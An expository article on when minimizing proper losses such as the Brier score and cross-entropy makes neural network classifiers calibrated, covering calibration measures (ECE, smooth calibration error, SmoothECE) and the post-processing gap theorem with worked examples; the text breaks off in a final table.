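# When minimizing a proper loss makes trained neural networks calibrated

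## Proper losses and what calibration asks of a forecaster

A neural network that classifies its inputs usually returns a probability with each answer, such as 0.9 that a photograph shows a cat or 0.2 that a borrower will default. The network is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.9 happen nine times in ten, and likewise for every other probability. Engineers train such networks by lowering a loss, which measures how badly the stated probabilities fit the recorded outcomes. The usual losses are proper, meaning that no stated probability does better on average than the true one. Training on a proper loss can produce a calibrated network, but it can also leave the network badly miscalibrated.

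Proper losses come from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters "playing the system" by stating whatever number would score best instead of the one they believed. He proposed a squared score under which forecasters gain nothing by doing this.

### Predictions, logits and two kinds of loss

Each case has a description x (such as the pixels of an image or this morning's pressure readings) and a label y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The true probability p(x) is the chance that y = 1 given x. A predictor f assigns every x a number f(x) between 0 and 1. We observe only the labels, not p(x), so we cannot directly check how far f is from p. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) treats loss minimization and calibration as two complementary ways to address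 this problem.

A network does not compute f(x) in one go. Its last layer computes a logit z, which can be any number, and the sigmoid function turns that into a probability:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 gives about 0.9, and no finite logit gives exactly 0 or 1. With more than two classes, the network computes one logit per class. The softmax function then raises e to each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to 1.

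Training lowers the training loss, which is the average loss over the training examples. Engineers care about the population loss, the expected loss on a new case from the same source. They estimate it with the test loss, an average over examples kept out of training. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the hope that, given independent cases and suitable regularity conditions, the predictor that minimizes the training loss should be close to the one that minimizes the population loss.

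With a proper loss, the true probabilities minimize the *population* loss, but they need not minimize the training loss on a finite sample. Suppose every description occurs exactly once in the training data. A sufficiently flexible network can then push its output towards 1 wherever the recorded label is 1 and towards 0 wherever it is 0, and its training loss will approach zero even if the true probability was 0.7 every time.

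### What makes a loss proper

Suppose an event has true probability p and the forecaster states v. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest at v = p, and strictly proper if it is lowest nowhere else. (Some of the literature flips the sign: Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a score that the forecaster maximizes. The idea is the same.)

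Squared loss, also known as the Brier score, is (y − v)². With probability p the event happens and the loss is (1 − v)²; otherwise it is v². The expected loss and its derivative in v are

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v²

−2p(1 − v) + 2(1 − p)v = 2(v − p)

The derivative is negative below p, zero at p and positive above it, so the minimum sits exactly at the true probability.

Cross-entropy, or log loss, is −log v if the event happens and −log(1 − v) if it does not. Here the expected loss and its derivative are

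−p log v − (1 − p) log(1 − v)

−p/v + (1 − p)/(1 − v) = (v − p) / (v(1 − v))

The denominator is positive for any v strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign again depends only on v − p, and the minimum is again at p. The two losses differ in how steeply they climb. At p = 0.7 and v = 0.99, the slope of the squared loss is 0.58 and that of cross-entropy is about 29, so cross-entropy penalizes false near-certainty heavily. In terms of the logit, though, the slope is just f − p, because the sigmoid's derivative, f(1 − f), cancels the denominator. Minimizing cross-entropy is also equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, which partly explains the loss's popularity.

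Some reasonable-looking losses are not proper, such as the absolute error |y − v|. Its expected value is p(1 − v) + (1 − p)v, which is linear in v with slope 1 − 2p. For p = 0.7 the slope is −0.4, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 minimizes the expected loss by stating 1, which is the kind of gaming Brier wanted to rule out.

His own illustration used ten actual forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, the best a forecaster with no skill could do by repeating one number. Forecasting 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. (His formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice the squared loss above, which is 0.095 for the actual forecasts and 0.21 for a constant 0.3.)

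If f(x) = p(x) minimizes the expected loss at each x, then f = p minimizes the population loss among all possible predictors. If the loss is strictly proper, this minimizer is unique except at values of x that occur with probability zero.

### Calibration and what it leaves open

A predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs,

E[y | f(x) = v] = v

A predictor is calibrated if, among all the cases where it outputs v, the event happens in a fraction v of them. The true probability p satisfies this, but so do many other predictors, including some that are nearly worthless. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

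*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case. The event has probability 0.9 in the first kind and 0.1 in the second. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated, because the event occurs in half of all cases, but its expected squared loss is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a predictor that outputs the true probabilities.

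A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) recall Foster and Vohra's surprising 1998 result that a forecaster can follow a procedure whose calibration error shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the outcomes.

A classifier can also fail in the opposite way. It might output 0.9 for cases where the true frequency is 0.7. Both numbers are above the 0.5 threshold, so correcting the output would not change any of its yes-or-no answers or its accuracy.

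A forecaster can get the overall average right and still be miscalibrated. For example, a forecaster might say 0.9 on half the days and 0.1 on the rest, when the event happens on 70% of the first group of days and 30% of the second. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.5, but neither forecast matches how often the event happens when it is given.

Calibration is useful, even though it is compatible with so much ignorance, mostly because people act on forecasts. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day brings a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one brings a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 0.1. The same rule is still best for someone who has only a calibrated forecast. Foster and Hart prove more generally that a calibrated forecaster is one whose audience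 can take the forecasts at face value without regret, whatever their gains and losses, as long as these are bounded. The audience can't do better by adjusting the forecasts, though a better-informed forecast would still lead to better decisions.

### Splitting the loss in two

The population loss mixes these two qualities, and for squared loss a few lines of algebra separate them. Write c for E[y | f], the frequency of the event among cases with the same output f. Then

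y − f = (y − c) + (c − f)

Square both sides and take the average over cases with a given output. Within such a group c and f are constants, and y − c averages to zero by the definition of c, so the cross term 2(y − c)(c − f) drops out. Averaging over all the groups leaves

E[(y − f)²] = E[(f − E[y|f])²] + E[Var(y|f)]

The first term is the squared calibration error, which measures the gap between what the forecaster states and what happens. The second is the refinement error, the variation in outcomes that remains among cases with the same forecast. For 0/1 labels, it equals the average of c(1 − c), which is small when the forecasts sort the cases into groups where the event nearly always or nearly never happens. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reports that older papers call the first term validity or reliability and the second sharpness or resolution.

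Now take a forecaster who says 0.9 on days when the frequency of rain is 0.7. On those days:

- The squared loss is 0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.
- The calibration error is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04.
- The refinement error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

Forecasting 0.7 instead would remove the 0.04. Changing the number cannot reduce the other 0.21, because it comes from days that the forecaster cannot tell apart.

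Suppose that these days make up half the year, and that on the other half the same forecaster says 0.2 and it rains 20% of the time. The forecaster's average loss over the year is then 0.205, of which 0.02 is calibration error and 0.185 is refinement error. Another forecaster who always states the base rate of 0.45 has no calibration error but a higher loss, 0.2475. A lower loss is therefore not, by itself, evidence of better calibration.

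Every proper loss has a split of this kind, but the measure of distance that replaces the squared gap and the measure of uncertainty that replaces the variance depend on the loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) traces the original split, for the Brier score, to Sanders in 1963. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends such a split from yes-or-no events to outcomes with any finite number of values. For cross-entropy, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the uncertainty is Shannon entropy. The forecaster who says 0.9 when the event's frequency is 0.7 has a cross-entropy of 0.765 (with natural logarithms), which splits into 0.154 of calibration error and 0.611 of refinement error.

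Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the refinement error into two parts. One comes from chance that no forecast based on the description x could remove. The other comes from information in x that is lost in the forecast. In their example, the constant output of 0.5 has a refinement error of 0.25, of which 0.09 is chance and 0.16 is lost information. Adjusting the outputs can remove calibration error, but recovering lost information requires a different predictor.

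### Calibrated on which cases?

Calibration depends on the distribution of cases as well as the model, because the averages above are taken over that distribution. Suppose a model outputs 0.7 for two kinds of case that it cannot tell apart, one with a true probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. If the two kinds are equally common, the event happens 70% of the time and the output is calibrated. If the second kind instead makes up three-quarters of the cases, the event happens only 60% of the time. The model then overstates the event's frequency, even though neither the model nor the true probability of any case has changed.

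The same thing can happen within a single population. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated over all patients but not over a small group with a particular medical history, so doctors would be right to distrust it for those patients. Calibration also doesn't determine a single correct probability for a given day. One calibrated forecaster can give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and another 30%, because each groups tomorrow with a different set of days. The predictor that equals p(x) everywhere avoids some of these problems because it stays calibrated under any mixture of the same kinds of case and within any group defined by the description x.

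### Short of the minimum

That predictor also minimizes a proper loss, which is why people believe that proper losses produce calibration. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, gives this reason for the good calibration of logistic regression, a simple classifier. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) cites the claim and rejects it as a general rule. Real training searches a limited family of predictors with an approximate method, and it usually stops far from the true probabilities.

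A network that got close to the true minimum would be close to calibrated, because the excess of its squared loss over the minimum is the calibration error plus the lost information, and neither can be negative. If the excess is large, calibration can be good or bad. In the earlier example with two kinds of case, whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a constant output of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 and is perfectly calibrated. A predictor that outputs 0.9 for the first kind and 0.67 for the second has almost the same loss, but its second output is far from the true probability of 0.1. We therefore can't use the argument from the ideal minimum to predict which of these a half-successful training run will resemble.

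Results in practice have also been mixed. According to Błasiok and colleagues, the small networks that researchers examined in 2005 were well calibrated, the much larger image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident, and newer image classifiers and language models are again surprisingly well calibrated, though their predictions are still typically far from the true probabilities. Engineers usually trained these networks on cross-entropy or another proper loss, so the choice of loss alone cannot explain the differences.

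## Measuring how far a network is from calibrated

Researchers call networks "overconfident" or "surprisingly well calibrated" based on measurements. No real network satisfies the definition of calibration exactly, so they report a number for how far it falls short. They have proposed many such measures, which can give very different results for the same network.

### Which probabilities have to match

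With more than two classes, researchers first have to choose which of the network's probabilities to check. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. Confidence calibration concerns only the network's top answer, which should be right 80% of the time when its probability is 0.8. Class-wise calibration concerns each class separately, so 80% of the photographs with a cat probability of 0.8 should show cats, and likewise for dogs and foxes. Calibration of the whole probability vector is stricter than either. Among the photographs given 0.1 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.7 for fox, 10% must show cats, 20% dogs and 70% foxes.

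A network can have calibrated confidence without being calibrated class by class. Suppose it answers "cat" with probability 0.8 on half the photographs and is right on 90% of those, and answers "dog" with probability 0.8 on the other half and is right on 70% of those. It is right 80% of the time overall, which matches its confidence, but its cat probabilities are too low and its dog probabilities too high.

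Even a network that is calibrated class by class can get the whole vector wrong. Here is an example with three equally common outputs:

| Network's output (cat, dog, fox) | Actual frequencies (cat, dog, fox) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.15, 0.05, 0.80 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.75 |
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.65 |

A cat probability of 0.10 appears in two rows, with cat frequencies of 15% and 5%, which average to the predicted 10%. The same cancellation happens for dogs at 0.10 and foxes at 0.70. The top answer is always "fox", so the confidence is calibrated too. However, none of the three rows has predicted probabilities that all match the class frequencies.

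Checking whole probability vectors is impractical for large problems. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images, so hardly any two images will get the same 1,000 probabilities. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) note in *Smooth ECE* that there is no agreed way to measure calibration with many classes. Researchers often settle for confidence calibration, which treats the network's confidence as a forecast of whether its top answer is right. The measures below are all for yes-or-no events like this one.

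### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The oldest tool is the reliability diagram. According to Błasiok and Nakkiran, meteorologists were already compiling tables of forecasts against observed frequencies in 1920 and later turned them into these plots. To draw one, we sort the test cases into bins by forecast and, for each bin, plot the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the fraction of cases in which the event happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. The bins can have equal widths or, as *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes, equal numbers of cases.

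Binned expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

binned ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |average forecast − observed frequency|

Suppose a forecaster has made 100 forecasts, which we sort into five bins:

| Bin | Cases | Average forecast | Events | Observed frequency | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
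| 0 to 0.2 | 30 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The binned ECE is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.09. Unlike the ECE, the diagram would also show the direction of the errors. Its points would form a line flatter than the diagonal because the low forecasts are too low and the high ones too high.

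If all 100 cases go in a single bin, the average forecast is 0.46 and the event happened 45 times, so the binned ECE drops to 0.01. Merging bins never raises the binned ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin and errors in the same direction just add up. Wide bins can therefore make a forecaster look better calibrated than it is.

Narrow bins, by contrast, exaggerate miscalibration when the test set is small. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten cases in a bin a forecast of 0.5, the observed frequency will differ from 0.5 by about 0.12 on average, purely by chance. Binned ECE counts this gap as miscalibration because it takes absolute values, which prevents chance errors in different bins from cancelling. With 1,000 cases in the bin, the average gap falls to about 0.013. Chance also inflates the expected score of a miscalibrated forecaster, so the same network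 will tend to look worse on a smaller test set. Błasiok and Nakkiran mention several proposals for adaptive bin widths and for correcting this bias.

### Two cases that break the measure

It's tempting to blame the bins for all this and do without them. The unbinned ECE compares each forecast with the frequency of the event among cases that get exactly that forecast:

ECE(f) = E[ |E[y | f(x)] − f(x)| ]

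Binned ECE is an attempt to estimate this quantity from a sample. But the unbinned ECE is itself flawed, because a slight change in the forecasts can change it greatly. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two equally likely cases, where the event never happens in the first and always happens in the second. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If the outputs change slightly, to 0.5 − e and 0.5 + e respectively, each forecast identifies its case and is wrong by 0.5 − e. At e = 0.01, the forecasts are 0.49 and 0.51, and the ECE is 0.49.

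So changing the forecasts by 0.01 has moved the ECE from 0 almost to 0.5, and a smaller change would have moved it even further. Yet the change did no harm, because the new forecasts are on the correct side of 0.5 and a threshold there now separates the two cases.

Binned ECE depends on where the bin edges fall. With ten equal bins, one edge is at 0.5, so the two forecasts land in different bins and the binned ECE is 0.49. With eleven equal bins, both forecasts land in the middle bin, where the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.5, so the binned ECE is 0. This example is extreme, but the choice of bins also matters for real networks. Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies, Nixon et al. (2019) and Minderer et al. (2021), in which changing the number of bins could change which of two models looked better calibrated.

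A neural network's outputs resemble the two-case example because the network can output any number between 0 and 1, so it will probably give every case a slightly different forecast. If only one test case has a forecast of exactly 0.48213, we can't estimate how often the event happens at that forecast. Treating each case as its own bin would turn the ECE estimate into the average of |y − f|, which is about 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are all close to 0.5. Błasiok and colleagues expect the ECE of such a network to greatly overstate how far it is from calibrated, even with unlimited data.

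### Distance to the nearest calibrated predictor

To say that a measure overstates something, we need a definition of the true amount. Błasiok and colleagues propose the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated:

distance from calibration = min over calibrated g of E|f(x) − g(x)|

In the two-case example, only two predictors are calibrated. One outputs 0.5 for both cases, and the other outputs 0 and 1. The forecasts 0.49 and 0.51 are each 0.01 away from 0.5, so their distance from calibration is 0.01. The distance also changes smoothly. As Gopalan and Hu explain, moving the forecasts by a given amount on average changes the distance by at most that amount.

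*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast exact method that works for all large problems. The paper does give a fast approximation for when the distribution of cases is known. When the distance has to be estimated from data, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible descriptions x, which is enormous for photographs.

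A more basic obstacle is that the distance depends on the descriptions as well as on the forecasts and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues construct two situations to show this. With one choice of numbers, a forecaster says 0.45 half the time and 0.55 the other half, and the event happens in 55% of the cases given 0.45 and 45% of the cases given 0.55.

In one situation, 90% of the cases are coin flips and the other 10% have certain outcomes. On that 10%, the forecaster gives 0.45 when the event is certain to happen and 0.55 when it is certain not to. Swapping those two forecasts on the 10% makes the forecaster perfectly calibrated and changes each of them by 0.1, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In the other situation, every case with a forecast of 0.45 has a 55% chance and every case with a forecast of 0.55 has a 45% chance. The nearest calibrated predictor is the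 constant 0.5, at a distance of 0.05. The forecasts and outcomes look identical in the two situations, so no amount of such data is enough to distinguish a distance of 0.01 from one of 0.05.

Błasiok and colleagues therefore also define a lower distance, the smallest distance from calibration compatible with the observed pattern of forecasts and outcomes. Researchers can estimate it using a measure that Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008.

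### Smooth calibration error

The smooth calibration error looks for a pattern in the errors y − f(x) that depends only on the forecast:

smCE(f) = max over w of E[ w(f(x)) × (y − f(x)) ]

Here w assigns a weight between −1 and 1 to each forecast, and the weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do (w is 1-Lipschitz). The maximum is large if w can be positive where events happen more often than forecast and negative where they happen less often. Without the Lipschitz restriction, the best w would jump between −1 and 1 as needed, and the maximum would be the ECE.

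In the two-case example, the errors are −0.49 at the forecast 0.49 and +0.49 at the forecast 0.51. An unrestricted w would use the weights −1 and 1 and give 0.49. A 1-Lipschitz w can differ by only 0.02 between the two forecasts, so it gives at most ½ × 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0049. For a general e, the smooth calibration error is e/2 − e², which goes to zero as e does.

The smooth calibration error also has a close relation to the lower distance. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

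½ × lower distance ≤ smCE ≤ 2 × lower distance

The link to the true distance is much looser, because the true distance is at least the lower distance and at most four times its square root. If the lower distance is 0.0001, for instance, the true distance is somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.04. Błasiok and colleagues also show that any measure that uses only forecasts and outcomes must have a quadratic gap of this kind.

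On a test set, the expectation becomes an average over the cases, and finding the best w is a linear program (maximizing a linear formula under linear constraints), which standard software can solve. The program's size grows in proportion to the number of cases. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that people who want to keep their bins add the average bin width to the binned ECE, which gives an upper bound on the distance from calibration. If the frequencies in the table of 100 forecasts held for the whole population, the bound would be 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.29, which is valid but not very informative. Narrower bins would need more data.

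### SmoothECE, step by step

Błasiok and Nakkiran suspect that binned ECE has stayed popular partly because people can read it off a reliability diagram, and the smooth calibration error has no such picture. Their alternative, SmoothECE, replaces the bins with a moving average:

1. For each test case, compute the error, y minus the forecast.
2. At every point t between 0 and 1, average the errors of all cases, with more weight on cases whose forecasts are close to t. The weights follow a bell curve of width σ, and the part of the curve that would spill past 0 or 1 is reflected back inside.
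3. Take the absolute value of this average, multiply it by the density of forecasts around t, and add up the results over all t.
4. Choose σ so that the total from step 3 equals σ itself.

The first three steps amount to the formula

smECE(σ) = ∫ | (1/n) Σ K(t, fᵢ) (yᵢ − fᵢ) | dt

where K is the bell curve and the sum runs over the n test cases. The fourth step looks odd at first. A very small σ brings back the faults of the ECE, because each forecast is compared almost only with itself, while a very large σ blurs real errors together until they cancel. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the total never rises as σ grows, so there is exactly one width at which the two are equal. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a binary search finds it quickly, which leaves the user with nothing to tune.

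Two inequalities from Błasiok and Nakkiran explain why this width is a sensible choice. For any σ,

lower distance ≤ smECE(σ) + σ

smECE(σ) ≤ (1 + 1/σ) × lower distance

At the chosen width, smECE(σ) = σ, so by the first inequality the lower distance is at most 2σ. The second inequality becomes σ² ≤ (1 + σ) × lower distance. Since σ is at most 1, SmoothECE is at most the square root of twice the lower distance. SmoothECE is therefore small exactly when the lower distance is small, though the two may differ a lot in size.

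The matching diagram plots a smoothed frequency curve against the diagonal and makes the line thicker where there are more forecasts. On Błasiok and Nakkiran's example data, SmoothECE is 0.138 and the ordinary ECE with 15 bins is 0.161.

Applied to two versions of the two-case example, the measures give very different numbers:

| Measure | Forecasts 0.49 and 0.51 | Forecasts 0.3 and 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
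| ECE | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Binned ECE, 10 equal bins | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Binned ECE, 11 equal bins | 0 | 0.30 |
| Distance from calibration | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| SmoothECE | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The forecasts 0.3 and 0.7 are better calibrated than 0.49 and 0.51 by the ECE, but worse calibrated by the distance from calibration, the smooth calibration error and SmoothECE. They are better forecasts, with a squared loss of 0.09 against 0.24, but they are further from the nearest calibrated predictor. That predictor is the constant 0.5, which has the highest loss of the three, 0.25.

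### Acting on nearly calibrated forecasts

People can take perfectly calibrated forecasts at face value, but forecasts with a small smooth calibration error can still mislead them badly. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this by reversing the forecasts in the two-case example. The bad predictor predicts 0.51 in the case where the event never happens and 0.49 in the case where it always does. Its smooth calibration error is e/2 + e², or 0.0051, close to the good predictor's 0.0049. But someone who acts whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 will be right every time with the good predictor and wrong every time with the bad one. Replacing each forecast v with 1 − v would correct every mistake.

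The remedy, which builds on earlier work, is to add noise to the forecast before acting on it. Draw a random number between −s and s, add it to the forecast, and cut off the result at 0 and 1. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for any proper loss with values between −1 and 1, no adjustment of the noisy forecast can lower the expected loss by more than a constant times

s + smCE / s

The first term comes from the noise, and the second comes from the remaining miscalibration. Setting s to the square root of the smooth calibration error balances the two, so the bound is proportional to that square root. The theorem does not cover cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.

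The proof starts with imaginary outcomes drawn from the probabilities given by the noisy forecasts. Because the loss is proper, the noisy forecast is optimal for these outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues then bound how much the expected loss can change when the real outcomes replace the imaginary ones. Averaging over the noise smooths out jumps in the loss, such as the one at a decision threshold, and leaves a function whose slope is at most a constant divided by s. The smooth calibration error limits how strongly such a function can correlate with the errors, which gives the term smCE / s.

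The bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Gopalan and colleagues construct forecasts with smooth calibration error at most of order ε, together with a proper loss and an adjustment for which the saving is at least a fixed fraction of s + ε/s.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it compares the noisy forecast only with adjustments of the *noisy* forecast. Noise with s = 0.07, roughly the square root of 0.005, would lower the error rate for a user of the bad predictor from 100% to 57%, but it would also lower the accuracy for a user of the good predictor from 100% to 57%. Both changes occur because the noise removes most of the information in forecasts this close to the threshold.

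A small ECE does limit how much any adjustment could reduce the loss, without added noise, and the bad predictor's ECE of 0.51 would have revealed the problem. But as Gopalan and colleagues point out, there is no efficient way to estimate the ECE from a sample of forecasts and outcomes. The measure that is easy to estimate supports decisions only after smoothing.

### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

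Despite its faults, ECE is still by far the most common measure, according to *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024). But the calculation may differ between two papers that report "ECE". One may cover only the confidence of the top answer, and the other the confidence of every class. The number of bins may also differ, as may whether the bins have equal widths or equal counts. The formula for combining the gaps varies too, as *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) mentions. In the table of 100 forecasts, averaging the gaps gives 0.09, averaging their squares gives 0.01, and taking the square root of that second average gives 0.10.

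The names of the newer measures are easy to confuse. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* lists two different measures called Smooth ECE. One is the SmoothECE of Błasiok and Nakkiran, and the other smooths the outcomes instead of the errors and uses a fixed width of 0.01. Both differ from the smooth calibration error, which was 0.005 in the two-case example, where SmoothECE was 0.06.

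Comparing scores computed with the same formula can still be misleading if the test sets differ. A smaller test set inflates binned ECE, and calibration itself depends on the mix of cases. These scores also don't distinguish forecasts that were too high from forecasts that were too low.

Calibration measures also leave out how informative the forecasts are. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) compared two methods of correcting a network's outputs. Its SmoothECE diagrams did not show sharpness, the part of a proper loss that the refinement error measures, so it was hard to choose between the methods. A fair comparison of two networks therefore needs to use the same calibration measure, settings and test cases for both, and to report a proper loss as well. The post-processing gap connects the two kinds of score by measuring how much a simple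 correction could reduce that loss.

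## Calibration error and the loss a simple correction could save

If a forecaster gives a 0.9 chance of rain on days when it rains 70% of the time, replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the expected loss. This correction uses only the forecast as input. A correction of this kind can lower a predictor's expected loss if and only if the predictor is miscalibrated. In the 2023 paper that rejected scikit-learn's general claim about proper losses, Błasiok and colleagues relate the size of the possible reduction to the size of the calibration error.

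### The exact version

A post-processing function κ takes a forecast v and returns another probability, κ(v). It never uses the description x, so two cases with the same forecast always get the same correction. Błasiok and colleagues begin with a statement about all such functions. Under a strictly proper loss, a predictor f is perfectly calibrated if and only if, for every κ,

E[loss(y, f(x))] ≤ E[loss(y, κ(f(x)))]

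To prove the first direction, we consider only the cases where a calibrated predictor outputs v. The event happens in a fraction v of them. A proper loss is lowest on average when the forecast equals that fraction, so replacing v with κ(v) can't reduce the average loss on these cases. This holds for each v, so it also holds over all cases.

For the other direction, suppose f is not calibrated, and let c(v) be the frequency of the event among cases with output v. The correction κ(v) = c(v) replaces each output with this frequency. Because the loss is strictly proper, the expected loss falls in groups where c(v) differs from v and stays the same in the others. Since f is miscalibrated, the groups where it falls make up a positive share of the cases, so the total expected loss falls.

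Only the second direction needs the loss to be *strictly* proper. For example, a loss that always equals 1 is proper, but no correction can lower it, even for a badly miscalibrated predictor.

For squared loss, the best κ reduces the loss by exactly the calibration term in the earlier split, E[(f − E[y|f])²]. This term is 0.02 for the forecaster who says 0.9 on half the days and 0.2 on the rest.

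Błasiok and colleagues knew of no earlier statement of this exact claim, but they point to a closely related one in Foster and Vohra's 1998 work. That version covers squared loss and considers only corrections that change a single forecast value.

A forecast can meet the condition without having a low loss. If two kinds of case are equally common and have true probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, always forecasting 0.5 gives a squared loss well above the minimum. Post-processing can't reduce this loss, because any function of a constant forecast is another constant, and no constant does better than 0.5.

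### Corrections that change gradually

The exact version has the same flaw as the ECE. In the two-case example with forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, an unrestricted κ could change 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1, which would cut the squared loss from 0.24 to 0, although the forecasts are only 0.01 away from being calibrated. Such an abrupt correction is also a poor guide to what training might achieve. Błasiok and colleagues don't expect neural networks to be able to express arbitrarily discontinuous functions of their own output.

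They therefore limit how quickly the adjustment can change. Write κ(v) = v + η(v), where η is the adjustment, and require η to be 1-Lipschitz and κ(v) to stay between 0 and 1. The post-processing gap for squared loss is the most that such a correction can save:

pGap(f) = E[(y − f(x))²] − min over allowed κ of E[(y − κ(f(x)))²]

If two forecasts differ by d, their adjustments differ by at most d. An allowed correction can therefore make two forecasts equal or move them up to twice as far apart, but it can't reverse their order.

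In the two-case example, the best allowed correction moves 0.49 to 0.48 and 0.51 to 0.52. The loss falls from 0.2401 to 0.2304, so the gap is 0.0097. If the two forecasts are swapped, so that the forecast is 0.51 when the event never happens and 0.49 when it always does, the best allowed correction moves both to 0.5, for a gap of 0.0101. Replacing each forecast v with 1 − v would put both on the correct side of 0.5, but it isn't allowed because the adjustment, 1 − 2v, changes twice as fast as v.

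### The theorem and its proof

The smooth calibration error (smCE) is the largest value of E[w(f(x)) × (y − f(x))] over 1-Lipschitz functions w with values between −1 and 1. The main theorem of Błasiok and colleagues is that, for any predictor and any distribution of cases,

smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 × smCE

Both halves of the proof expand a square. For the upper bound, take any allowed correction with adjustment η. Its expected loss is

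E[(y − f − η)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2E[(y − f)η] + E[η²]

so it saves

2E[(y − f)η] − E[η²]

The adjustment η is a 1-Lipschitz function of the forecast with values between −1 and 1, so E[(y − f)η] is at most smCE. The second term can only reduce the saving, so no allowed correction can save more than 2 × smCE.

For the lower bound, we start with a pattern in the errors and build a correction from it. Take any w from the definition of smooth calibration error and let

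c = E[(y − f)w]

Adjust each forecast by c × w. The expected loss becomes

E[(y − f − cw)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2c² + c²E[w²]

Since w² is at most 1, the saving is at least 2c² − c² = c². Choosing the w with the largest c gives a saving of at least smCE².

We still have to check that this correction is allowed. The number c lies between −1 and 1, so cw changes no faster than w. If f + cw falls below 0 or above 1, we clip it to the boundary. Clipping moves the forecast closer to both possible labels, so it can only lower the loss. It also keeps the adjustment 1-Lipschitz, because the minimum or maximum of two 1-Lipschitz functions is 1-Lipschitz.

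An adjustment of s × w saves at least 2sc − s², which is largest at s = c. A smaller adjustment would lose some of the saving, and a larger one might overshoot.

### How tight the bounds are

Błasiok and colleagues show that neither constant can be improved. For the lower bound, they use a fair coin with a forecast of 0.5 + e. There is only one forecast value, so w is a number between −1 and 1. The average error is −e and the best w is −1, so the smooth calibration error is e. The squared loss is 0.25 + e², and correcting the forecast to 0.5 reduces it to 0.25. The gap is therefore e², exactly the square of the smooth calibration error.

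The two-case example shows that the factor of 2 in the upper bound cannot be reduced. For forecasts 0.5 − e and 0.5 + e, the gap is e − 3e² and twice the smooth calibration error is e − 2e². Their ratio approaches 1 as e shrinks.

| Predictor | smCE² | pGap | 2 × smCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin, forecast 0.51 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
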